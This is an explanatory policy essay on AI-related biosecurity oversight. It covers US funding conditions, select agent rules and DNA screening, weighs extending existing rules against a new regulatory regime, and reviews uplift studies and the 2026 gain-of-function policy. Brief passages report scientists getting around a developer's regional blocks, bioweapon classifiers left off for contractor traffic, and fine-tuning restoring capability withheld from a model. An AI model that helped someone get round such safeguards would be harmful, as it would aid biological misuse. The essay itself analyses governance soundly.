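# Can Extending Existing Regulation Close the Gaps in AI-Biosecurity Oversight?

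## Who oversees AI-related biological risk now

AI-biosecurity oversight is the mix of laws, funding terms and company policies through which governments and developers try to keep artificial intelligence from helping anyone make or release a dangerous biological agent. Very little of it began as AI policy. Governments wrote the older parts for laboratories, pathogen lists, exports and synthetic DNA orders, and the newer laws on general-purpose AI treat biology as one risk among several. The United States in particular has yet to settle whether agencies and legislatures can extend these rules to AI tools or have to build a new regime. The White House issued a new policy on high-risk biological research in July 2026 and another on screening DNA orders in November.

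Biosafety means measures against accidents in which a dangerous agent infects a worker or escapes from a laboratory. Biosecurity means measures against theft, misuse or deliberate release of such agents, and against misuse of related knowledge. The two overlap in practice (a locked freezer serves both), but much of the older American guidance is about accidents. *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), a report from the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of the US Congress, lists the general laboratory manual and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) rules on recombinant DNA as addressing biosafety alone. Neither does much to address malicious use of AI tools.

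### Two kinds of AI tool

Two kinds of AI tools are relevant here, and the difference between them largely determines which safeguards can work. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is usually a large language model, which is trained on text and answers in text. Anyone, biologist or not, can ask it to summarize papers, plan an experiment, write analysis code or work out why a procedure failed. A biological AI model takes in and produces molecular data. Its developers train it mainly on protein or DNA sequences, and it can predict how a protein will fold or what a mutation will do, or generate entirely new sequences. Evo 2, for example, was trained on about nine trillion base pairs, the units of DNA. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to write whole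 genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory.

A developer can train a general-purpose model to refuse dangerous requests, and can add a classifier, a second program that reads the traffic and blocks some of it. Refusal training works poorly on a model that handles only sequences, because a string of DNA letters doesn't show what the user wants it for. Chan and colleagues therefore rely mostly on controls outside the model, especially on who gets access to it. But access is already loose. They cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of the 57 leading tools it examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, they can no longer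 monitor its users or withdraw it.

Agents can combine the two kinds. An agent is a language model that plans a task and operates other software, so it can run a biological model, check the result and write instructions for laboratory equipment. Junior researchers used one such system, CRISPR-GPT, to carry out gene edits successfully. A rule written for chatbots or for protein design programs may fit the combination poorly.

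### From data to laboratory

Several steps lie between a dataset and a living organism, and in the United States the responsible body changes at almost every one.

Building a biological model starts with data such as DNA sequences, protein structures and measurements of what a mutation does. How good the model can become depends heavily on the quality and quantity of this data. Individual databases set their own standards for access, as Kuiken (2023) noted in *Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences*. Developers can also leave data out of training, as Evo 2's developers did with the genomes of viruses that infect humans. Other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability by training the model further, so excluding data gives some protection, but not a great deal.

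Next, a developer trains a model, tests it and decides who may use it. American oversight at this step consists mostly of rules that companies impose on themselves, though the EU's AI Act does put legal duties on developers of general-purpose models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes releasing one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organizations that apply and pass a check. Companies also enforce their own rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes working scientists who got around the company's regional blocks and used Claude for research with both peaceful and harmful applications, though the company does not assert that they meant harm.

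When a user first gets a design out of the model, it is only a file, and the July 2026 research policy mostly does not regulate this stage. According to the Congressional Research Service's November overview, *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the policy applies once researchers plan to make or modify an agent in work that meets its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. It does not prohibit purely computational work unless an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern, takes part.

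The design is only a file until a commercial supplier, or a benchtop machine in the user's own laboratory, synthesizes the DNA from its sequence. Biosecurity specialists have long seen synthesis as the natural place for a check because every design has to go through it, whichever model it came from. The November 2026 screening policy requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy only from certified suppliers, under standards that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is to write.

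The last step is laboratory work, which involves putting the DNA into cells, growing the result, measuring what it does and, very often, finding out why it did not work. The measurements become new data, and the cycle starts again. In an automated laboratory, robots run part of the cycle with little human help. The strongest US oversight at this step comes from the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates the possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins.

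The table gives the main federal instrument at each step.

| Step | Instrument | Legal form | Agency in charge | Who escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Databases' own access rules | Voluntary | None | Users of open databases |
| Model | Developers' safety frameworks | Voluntary | None | Developers without a framework |
| Design | July 2026 research policy | Funding condition | Research funding agencies | Most purely computational work |
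| Synthesized DNA | November 2026 screening policy | Funding condition | White House; NIST for standards | Buyers without federal life sciences funds |
| Laboratory work | Select agent rules | Statute and regulation | Health and Agriculture departments | Work on unlisted agents |

Only the oversight in the bottom row is legally binding. AI is most involved in the model and design rows, where oversight depends on a company's own policy or on whether the researcher takes federal money.

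### What each legal form can do

The select agent program is based on a statute, a law passed by Congress, so it applies to everyone who does the work it covers, regardless of who funds them, and violators face legal penalties. Facilities that hold a listed agent and people with access to it must register, and the government checks those people's backgrounds. In 2022 the program's register included 187 entities with biosafety level 3 laboratories and 8 with laboratories at level 4, the highest level of containment. They included companies and private institutions as well as universities and federal bodies. No other instrument in the table covers private laboratories as reliably.

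Congress usually orders an agency to fill in the details of a law, and the regulations the agency issues are also legally binding. The agency can amend them without going back to Congress. The Health and Agriculture departments maintain the select agent list this way, and when they add a pathogen, everyone in the country who holds it comes under the program. However, they cannot go further than the statute allows. It covers biological agents and toxins, which makes it hard to use for regulating a dataset or a model.

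A funding condition works more like a contract. The White House or an agency sets a policy that has no legal force of its own, agencies write it into the terms of their grants, and whoever accepts the money accepts the policy. Some conditions also cover research that the grant does not fund. The NIH rules on recombinant and synthetic DNA apply to all such research at any institution that takes NIH money for some of it, including privately funded projects. If a recipient breaks the rules, the agency can take back the grant or refuse the next one, so a university that depends on federal grants will treat the conditions as close to compulsory. But a start-up funded by venture capital has no grant to lose, and the Congressional Research Service noted in 2024 that these policies generally do not cover privately funded research.

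Voluntary guidance is not binding by itself, but agencies can give it force for some laboratories without a vote by a legislature. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and NIH publish the standard laboratory manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, as voluntary guidance. It sets out the four biosafety levels, from open benches for harmless microbes up to full containment. Some agencies make following the manual a condition of certain grants, and the select agent regulations recommend it to laboratories that are drawing up their safety plans.

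Companies' safety frameworks have had less of this hardening. OpenAI published its current framework, which covers biological risk among others, in May 2026. Anthropic has a similar policy. It began running classifiers against biological weapons requests in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had that access. The figures come from Anthropic's own risk report, which the company deserves some credit for publishing. Still, the weakness of self-governance is that the company that had the lapse is also the one that looks for it and decides what to do about it.

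In its November 2026 overview, the Congressional Research Service found that no single federal law governs biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties beyond those of the select agent program, which covers only certain agents and toxins. It had found the same in August 2024. The White House issued both of its 2026 policies between those dates, but neither is a statute, so the finding did not change. The Service also reported that Congress has passed no law giving an agency broad regulatory authority over AI, in biology or elsewhere, and that the screening policy puts duties on DNA suppliers and their customers but not necessarily on the developers of the models that produce the designs.

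### How much AI adds to the risk

AI developers themselves believe that AI adds something to what a determined person can already do. In its September 2026 system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making known chemical or biological weapons. The company described this as a conservative assumption, and rated the catastrophic risk that remains after its safeguards as "low, but still not negligible". It also judged that the model could not replace the few world-class specialists needed to make a novel weapon. Biology experts who tested the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for the help it offered. Reviewers also found order-of-magnitude scaling errors and figures that proved to be guesses, and users who did not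 know enough to challenge such mistakes tended to carry them forward. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about novel weapons for Mythos 5.2 in November, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi that quotes the card at length. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 as "High" for biological and chemical capability, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In each case the company assessed its own product, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urged Anthropic to bring in third parties and commission independent risk assessments. OpenAI's model has had an outside check from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, whose *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a highly capable model but no distinct step up in biological capability from earlier ones.

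Independent studies have found that language models help novices substantially with biology tasks on a computer, but have shown no clear benefit in the laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to 13 hours on computer-based problems and found those with language models 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in a physical laboratory, in which 153 novices attempted tasks that together model part of the work of producing a virus. Four participants with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. On a typical single task, the researchers estimated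 a 1.4-fold gain, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with no benefit or with more than a doubling. So few people finished in either group that the trial was unlikely to detect a modest effect on the whole workflow. It also tested models from mid-2025, which are now several generations old. The novices' lack of hands-on skill was probably not the only obstacle, because SecureBio and the think tank RAND reviewed the transcripts and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Newer models may give more accurate advice, though a lack of hands-on skill is harder to fix with software.

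The usual reply to such findings is that a design must still be built and tested. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, points out that AI-enabled designs are digital predictions that do no physical harm until someone produces them. The Congressional Research Service notes that many of these designs may not be viable. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera calculates that a project with seven consecutive steps, each with a 50% chance of working, would succeed less than 1% of the time, and that help with a few of the steps would still leave the overall chance of success very low.

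The arithmetic is right, but it assumes one attempt per step, and modest help at every step can greatly change the result. Raising all seven chances from 50% to 70% increases the overall chance of success about tenfold, from about 0.8% to about 8%. Nobody has measured the real figures, and for an untrained person some of them are surely far below 50%. The reply is therefore a good reason to doubt that today's models enable novices to make weapons. It is weaker for trained people and organized groups, who are more likely to succeed at lab work to begin with and can pool their skills. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that experiments then confirmed. They also describe a test in which a language model wrote the scripts for a liquid-handling robot, and the robot assembled DNA with the expected sequence.

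## The arguments for extending existing rules and for building a new regime

The United States has no single biosecurity law and may not need one. An agency can sometimes close a gap by rewriting a definition, and Congress can sometimes close one by making a voluntary practice compulsory. People call both "extending existing rules", but the two differ greatly in how much political effort they take and how long they last.

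An agency can extend a rule under its existing powers, without new legislation, by changing who or what the rule covers or what it requires. The Health and Agriculture departments do this whenever they add a pathogen to the select agent list, and the White House did it twice in 2026 when it rewrote the terms of federal research funding. Legislators can also extend an existing regime by statute, either widening it or making it binding. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 would do this for DNA synthesis by having the Commerce Department issue regulations, backed by civil penalties, that make the voluntary screening of orders mandatory. The bill has stalled in committee, according to *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a 2026 report from Harvard University's Belfer Center. A new regime creates duties and an enforcing authority where neither existed, as a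 law requiring developers to get a license before releasing a powerful biological AI model would.

Extending existing rules by statute can come close to building a new regime. The screening bill, for instance, would give the Commerce Department new powers over DNA suppliers. But many suppliers already screen orders using software and lists of dangerous sequences, so officials would be building on an existing practice. They would have much less to build on if they had to license biological models.

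"Integrated" oversight, which many authors call for, is just as loose a term. It can mean one statute, one agency or one coordinated process. China has an overarching statute, the Biosecurity Law of 2021. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that the law requires risk classification for biotechnology research, bars individuals from possessing controlled biological equipment and carries penalties of up to 10 million yuan. Laboratory protocols and ethics reviews still have their own regulations, so even China has several sets of rules to reconcile. The Belfer Center means one agency when it complains that the United States lacks a single AI-biosecurity regulator. It also describes a plan by Allison Berke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security to divide the oversight of biological data among four agencies, with a White House office coordinating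 them. This form of integration could begin without a new agency or a new law.

### Five kinds of gap

Four questions show where a rule falls short, and each has its own kind of gap.

| Gap | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whom does the rule cover? | A start-up with no federal grant is outside a funding condition |
| Trigger | What sets it off? | A researcher designs a dangerous sequence on a computer, but the rule applies only to work with living material |
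| Duty | What must they do? | A DNA supplier compares each order with a list but learns little about the customer |
| Authority | Who can enforce it? | A developer breaks its own safety policy, and no official can order it to stop |

A duty gap is easy to miss because the rule appears to be working. Edward You gives an example in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*. He represented the FBI when the government wrote its first guidance for DNA suppliers, published in 2010. The drafters wanted to know what people were ordering and what they intended to do with it. They had the expertise to address the first question and produced lists of sequences, but they did much less about intent. Suppliers still work within this approach.

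The fifth gap is between agencies. Even when each does its own job properly, there may be nobody following a project from the model to the laboratory, or two agencies may apply different standards to the same thing. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* gives the example of a DNA order that may get a strict or a light review depending on the supplier's industry group membership, the national guidance, the customer's funding source and the capacity of local institutions.

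How much new law a government needs depends largely on the kind of gap. An agency can often fix a trigger or a duty itself by adding to a list or revising its guidance, if its statute allows. But it cannot apply a funding condition to a company that doesn't receive the funding, or give itself the power to impose penalties. Closing those gaps requires legislation, though not necessarily a new regime.

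### The case for extension

In March 2026, the White House made the case for extension in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which urges Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules, but to rely on existing regulators with expertise in their subjects and on industry-led standards. The R Street Institute, a think tank, endorsed this approach in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*. The White House framework does not mention biology. It comes closest when it asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies can understand what the most advanced models can do and plan for any concerns.

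Supporters of extending existing rules can argue that it is faster than passing new laws. Since 2023, members of Congress have introduced several bills on AI and biosecurity. The Belfer Center found that most made no progress, and that the one the House passed, in 2025, would have required only an assessment of terrorist uses of AI. Over roughly the same period, two administrations issued a screening framework and a research policy in 2024 and replacements for both in 2026.

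Existing regulators also have definitions that have been tested in practice. Review committees have argued for years over which experiments make a pathogen more dangerous. Officials testing an AI model can use the resulting list to check whether the model can help make a virus spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape a vaccine. A new agency would probably produce much the same list, but later.

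A more practical argument for extending existing rules is that it would burden institutions less. A university that already sends its experiments to a biosafety committee can add questions about AI to the form. A second agency would mean a second application, and institutions are already struggling with the rules they have. *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences* (2025) reports surveys and interviews with biosafety officers and scientists, who varied significantly in how they interpreted federal requirements and in their capacity to comply. The argument is even stronger where trained inspectors are scarce. In *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence*, Masisi, Amougou and colleagues (2026) favor building AI into the existing reviews of African regulators over adding regulations.

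All of this assumes that agencies have the power to extend their rules, which has become less certain in the United States. For forty years the courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. In another case that term, the Court gave companies more opportunity to challenge old regulations. If the Health Department decided that a dataset was a "biological agent", a court might once have deferred to it, but the department would now have a much harder time persuading a court to accept that reading.

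Irowa-Omoregie, Sanghavi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal patterns in biosecurity-related regulation before and after Loper Bright*, looked for signs that agencies had already pulled back. They counted federal rules, proposed rules and notices containing any of six terms, such as "biosecurity" and "gene synthesis", in the year before the *Loper Bright* decision and the year after. The total fell from 79 to 62, while overall federal regulatory output rose by 2%. Documents on gene synthesis, which has no statute of its own, fell from eight to one, but documents containing terms with a clear statutory basis increased.

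The pattern fits the theory, but the numbers are too small to prove much. The overall fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.178). The fall for gene synthesis was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for irrelevant documents, which made up nearly half of the sample they checked. A second database contained six documents on gene synthesis from after the decision, while the first contained one. The biggest problem for the theory is that output held steady or rose for every term until January 2025 and dropped only after the change of administration, so the new government's priorities may explain most of the fall. The legal risk is real regardless of the counts, and it is a reason for Congress to write clearer statutes, which would strengthen existing agencies.

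Rules extended under existing powers are also easy to undo. In 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI used an old statute, the Defense Production Act, to make developers report to federal agencies on models trained with biological sequence data. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025. Both presidents acted quickly and without a vote in Congress.

### A proposal that uses old precedents for a new law

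In an August 2024 *Science* article, *AI and biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues asked governments to pass legislation on advanced biological models. Under their proposal, a US federal agency could require a narrow class of models to undergo independent evaluation before release and impose safety measures if necessary. No agency has that power, so the proposal is a new regime by the definitions above.

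But they defended it almost entirely by citing precedent. They argued that society does not rely on scientists' voluntary promises to protect human subjects or handle live Ebola virus safely, and should not rely on AI developers' promises either, because developers are under pressure to publish quickly and often know little about biosecurity. To close the coverage gap, they wanted models to be evaluated regardless of who funds them, just as the Food and Drug Administration requires ethical standards in any human trial that supports a drug approval, whoever pays for it.

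The hard part was deciding which models to include. In 2024, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed two groups. The first was models trained on very large amounts of biological data with very large amounts of computing power, for example more than 10²⁶ operations. The second was models trained with less computing power but on especially sensitive data that few people can get, such as new measurements linking a virus's genes to its capacity for pandemic spread. Regulators could adjust the definition within limits and would start from a presumption of openness.

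Several of the same researchers have since changed their emphasis. In 2025 they worked on "capabilities of concern", which describe what a model can do, such as predict more transmissible variants of a pandemic pathogen, rather than how large it is. In 2026, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, by Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, proposed graded access to the riskiest datasets, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Pannu told Axios, in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data poses meaningful risks, so developers who want to leave dangerous data out have to guess. The group's 2024 question about which models to cover has therefore become a question about capabilities and data, which existing bodies could start answering before any new law passes.

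### The case for a new regime

Advocates of a new regime first point out that governments wrote most biosecurity law when the danger was that somebody might steal, ship or spill a sample of a natural pathogen. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* surveys treaties, select agent laws, export controls and research rules and concludes that a few jurisdictions have begun to bring synthetic DNA expressly within their law, but the vast majority have not. Governments that have not yet covered synthetic DNA are unlikely to have covered files that describe it. However, the few that have begun did so by amending their existing frameworks, which suggests that governments can adapt the old laws if they want to.

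A patchwork of rules is also easier to evade. Honest scientists will mostly follow whatever rules apply, but someone with bad intentions can look for the supplier, funder or country with the fewest rules. A single national regime would remove the weak points within a country but would not cover suppliers abroad, so the Belfer Center wants the United States to put its own safeguards in place and then pursue a treaty.

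The coverage gap is the best argument for a new regime, because much of the most capable AI is in private hands. The Belfer report found that federal agencies can regulate advanced AI in part, under statutes on defense production, exports and economic emergencies, but that comprehensive oversight would need new legislation. Officials have no general power to license these models, review them before release, require outside audits or stop a deployment. Companies have their own policies, but the report notes that the April 2025 version of OpenAI's allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a model without equivalent ones. The clause is understandable in a competitive market, but it means that the least careful company can affect how careful the others are. The November 2026 screening policy, which came after the report, does not answer the criticism because it is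 a condition of funding.

Despite this diagnosis, the Belfer Center recommends against direct government regulation, because Congress is slow, the necessary experts are scarce and expensive, and a poorly staffed agency would come to depend on the companies it regulates. It prefers a "private regulatory market", an idea from the economist Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The government would set safety outcomes and license private firms to check for them, and these firms could impose requirements and fines on developers. Developers would pay for the system but could not choose which firm examined them. The Center acknowledges that the firms might still be too lenient with an industry that funds them, as credit rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis.

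The same report mostly recommends extending existing rules for biology itself. It recommends that Congress adopt the core of the screening bill, and it would apply export-control concepts to domestic sales of sensitive laboratory equipment, partly because the definitions already exist. Although the report strongly criticizes the current patchwork, it proposes building something new only where it finds nothing to extend, mainly in the oversight of AI models.

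Aveggio, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology*, give another reason to start afresh. They argue that current biosecurity policies are not ready for AI-designed threats, and that building security in from the start works better than adding it later, which causes delay and resentment. But they are writing about research projects and infrastructure, and the argument doesn't transfer easily to law. One tool they recommend, a condition on grants, is also among the oldest in American biosecurity.

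### What a panel of experts thought

There is limited evidence on what specialists think of the existing rules. For *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, which collects expert opinion in rounds so that participants can revise their answers after learning what the group thinks. They interviewed 13 biosecurity experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland in February 2024, then held two survey rounds and two workshops. Twelve of the experts took part in the surveys and ten in the workshops.

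The panel agreed that biosafety legislation was sufficient as of 2024, but also that existing regulations and safeguards would not keep pace with synthetic biology and that governments could not adapt their measures quickly or flexibly enough. These views are compatible, because a law can be adequate today but too slow to change, and the obvious fix is then a faster procedure for changing it. The first finding may also be narrower than it seems, because biosafety legislation deals mainly with accidents. The experts were more worried about misuse. They ranked poor awareness of risk, insufficient training and weak monitoring of access to high-security laboratories as the most serious weaknesses, and considered awareness and training the most effective response. A government could do much to address all three weaknesses without a new regime.

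The experts criticized existing oversight as fragmented and inconsistent, and Sabra and colleagues then proposed an "overarching governance framework" of awareness-raising, training and monitoring, adaptable rules and stronger treaties. But the researchers wrote the framework afterwards from the survey results, workshop notes and literature, so the panel's agreement does not extend to all of it. Much like supporters of extension, they also acknowledge that governance has historically changed in small steps, and expect that piecemeal reforms would bring measurable improvements and might open the way to larger reforms.

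Thirteen people from three neighboring countries cannot represent the field. None of them was an AI specialist, which the researchers regret, and they answered in 2024, before the newer models and both of the new American policies. Some of the agreement is also weaker than it sounds. Besides full consensus, the study counts a "weak tendential consensus" when at least 75% of answers fall within three neighboring points on a scale. Most of the scales had five points, and on those, twelve people answering at random would meet that threshold about half the time. The findings on legislation met the stricter standard, but some of those on how to raise awareness did not. In a larger set of interviews that Chan and colleagues cite, 74% of 130 people in academia, government, industry and policy wanted clearer governance standards, which either an existing agency or a new one could write.

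Advocates of a new regime also assume that a legislature will act, although Sabra and colleagues observe that the lack of confirmed cases of misuse reduces enthusiasm for preventive laws. They assume that the regime can recruit specialists, whom AI companies can pay far more. Finally, they assume that a definition of a dangerous model will not be outdated by the time the legislation passes, but the researchers who proposed one in 2024 were working on other approaches within a year.

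### Controlling physical steps instead of models

A third group thinks that both sides are spending too much effort on models. In *AI Biorisk*, an essay published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in early 2024, Dean Ball argues that AI is the wrong place to intervene because nobody can enforce the rules there. The biological data and software needed to train a model are free online, and the computing power can be cheap. Ball's example is a model for designing mRNA sequences that someone could have trained for about $1,000 on a cloud service. He argues that limits based on computing power become outdated quickly, since developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from smaller models, and that a fine from the Commerce Department would not deter someone planning an attack.

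Ball reasons that to keep such tools from that person, a government would have to remove datasets, open models and programming tools from the internet, which would require something like China's national firewall. Physical equipment is easier to control, so Ball would restrict exports of DNA synthesis machines, make screening of orders mandatory and require cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, to verify their customers' identities. He does accept standards for AI in particular uses, such as medical devices, because regulators like the Food and Drug Administration can already enforce them.

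This is a strong objection to any rule that depends on controlling open weights, because no license requirement can bring back the potentially dangerous biological tools that are already open. The objection is weaker against rules for models that stay on a company's own servers, where a government has to deal with only a few developers, who can monitor use and cut off customers. Such a rule would not stop everyone, but it could delay the spread of the most capable systems. Ball's argument seems to treat a rule that misses some people as hardly worth having. He also relied on a January 2024 RAND study that found no significant benefit from language models in planning an attack. Models have improved much since then, though the laboratory evidence is still unclear.

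Physical controls also have gaps. Bloomfield and colleagues responded in 2024 that screening DNA orders is critical but insufficient, because people with the right expertise have long had other ways to obtain genetic material. The Belfer Center judges that physical obstacles still matter but are getting weaker. The third view also does not settle the choice between extending existing rules and building a new regime, because Ball's mandatory screening would require an act of Congress to bind every supplier.

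### Britain's attempt at extension

Britain has tried extending existing rules as a national policy. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces how successive governments left AI to existing regulators, each responsible for the uses of AI in its own sector. When ministers wanted rules on online harms, they dropped a plan for a new regulator and gave the work to Ofcom, the existing communications regulator. In 2020, four regulators set up a forum to coordinate their work on digital matters.

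The government knew the weaknesses of this approach. Its 2021 AI strategy listed contradictory rules across sectors and overlapping responsibilities among agencies, and in 2022 it responded with a common set of principles. ChatGPT then drew attention to a gap that coordination could not close. The regulators supervised the use of AI, but none of them was responsible for overseeing the development of the most powerful models. In 2023 the government founded an institute to study the risks but did not regulate the developers. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised legislation to fill the gap.

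Ritchie and colleagues want a flexible new regulator for the most advanced AI, but they are more cautious about regulating biological design tools. For these tools, *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests that governments might do better to start with risk assessments based on the scientific literature and voluntary guidelines written with industry than to restrict access. One can reasonably favor both a new regime for general-purpose models and a slower approach for biological ones.

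The promised bill has not appeared. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* (September 2026) found no progress under the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, although Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for a bill. British officials have threatened AI companies with legislation if they are not open about new models, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (October 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

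On November 30, Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The full text adds that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and that AI should stay out of the hands of "bad actors". Britain hopes to secure a "Manchester Compact" on these points when it leads the G20 in 2027. On December 2, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law.

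Britain's experience therefore supports both sides. Its government relied on existing regulators for years before concluding, as advocates of a new regime would have predicted, that they could not cover the development of advanced models. It then went more than two years without producing the law it had promised, a delay that supporters of extension would have predicted. The wait may be long, because the agreement Burnham wants would need the United States to take part, and President Trump told the United Nations in September that his country "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI.

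## Extending research oversight to biology done on computers

The United States has built its oversight of risky biological research almost entirely by extending rules under existing powers. Since 2012, successive administrations have changed which experiments need special review, each time by rewriting the terms of federal research funding. The latest version, dated July 20, 2026, bans federal funding for a category of experiments. It also distinguishes designing an organism on a computer from making one, and applies very little oversight to the design work.

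### From bird flu to Executive Order 14292

The rules go back to a controversy that began in 2011, when scientists announced that they had made an H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes how researchers then voluntarily halted such work and the government wrote new policies. A 2012 policy had federal agencies search the projects they funded for "dual-use research of concern", meaning research that someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. A 2014 policy gave universities and other institutions a similar duty. Both policies applied to the same 15 agents and toxins.

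Research that might make a virus more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research, got separate rules. The Obama administration paused funding for some of it in 2014, and the first Trump administration allowed it again in 2017 if a Health Department panel vetted the riskiest experiments. Critics complain that the panel reviewed only a handful of projects and let almost all of them proceed unchanged (Britschgi, 2025, *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*). The agencies that funded the work also decided which projects needed the extra scrutiny.

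The Biden administration merged the two sets of rules in May 2024. More studies would need special review, though the policy was narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The policy also mentioned in silico research, which scientists do wholly on computers. According to Walsh and Gronvall (2025), in *Virologist Opinions*, the government's biosecurity advisory board had not recommended covering such work. The White House nevertheless encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee models that could directly enable the design of a new agent or a pandemic pathogen.

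That policy never took effect. Institutions had prepared for it to start on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. It also ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern and countries with weak oversight. Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research* adds that agencies had to suspend such research elsewhere until the new policy was ready and to plan for work done without federal money.

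The 120-day deadline for the replacement policy passed on September 2, 2025, and the policy became public nearly eleven months later, on July 28, 2026. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who reviewed drafts as a contractor for NIH, told Britschgi that the arguments he heard were mostly about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds. The final policy provides a faster review for work critical to national security, but no general exemption.

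Meanwhile, NIH tried to apply the order's definition. In June 2025 it required grant holders to review their own ongoing work, and in July it suspended 40 projects. Even opponents of gain-of-function research criticized the list, because it included bacterial and fungal projects with minimal risk to the public and almost no work on viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who opposes such research, accused NIH's virology staff of deliberately leaving their projects out. He offered no proof of their motives, but the episode shows how much a broad definition depends on the people who apply it.

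### Seven outcomes in place of a list

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research has two parts. The work must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
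- disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it;
- making it resistant to useful treatments or preventive measures, or helping it evade detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

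The work must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as serious agricultural losses or a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, traces most of the outcomes to the Fink Report, a 2004 National Academies study of biotechnology and terrorism. The new policy applies them to a wider range of organisms. Under the 2012 and 2014 policies, a reviewer first checked whether the agent was on the list. The new policy covers any microorganism or infectious material, or any component of one, that can harm a living thing, whether it is natural, engineered or synthesized. The Biden policy had already partly widened that range, because its category for pandemic pathogens applied whatever organism the researchers started with.

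Dropping the list closes a trigger gap that matters for AI, because a biological model can propose a protein or virus that has never existed, and officials cannot list an agent nobody has thought of. The policy also covers the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. No one has made one, so there is no specimen or species name to put on a conventional pathogen list.

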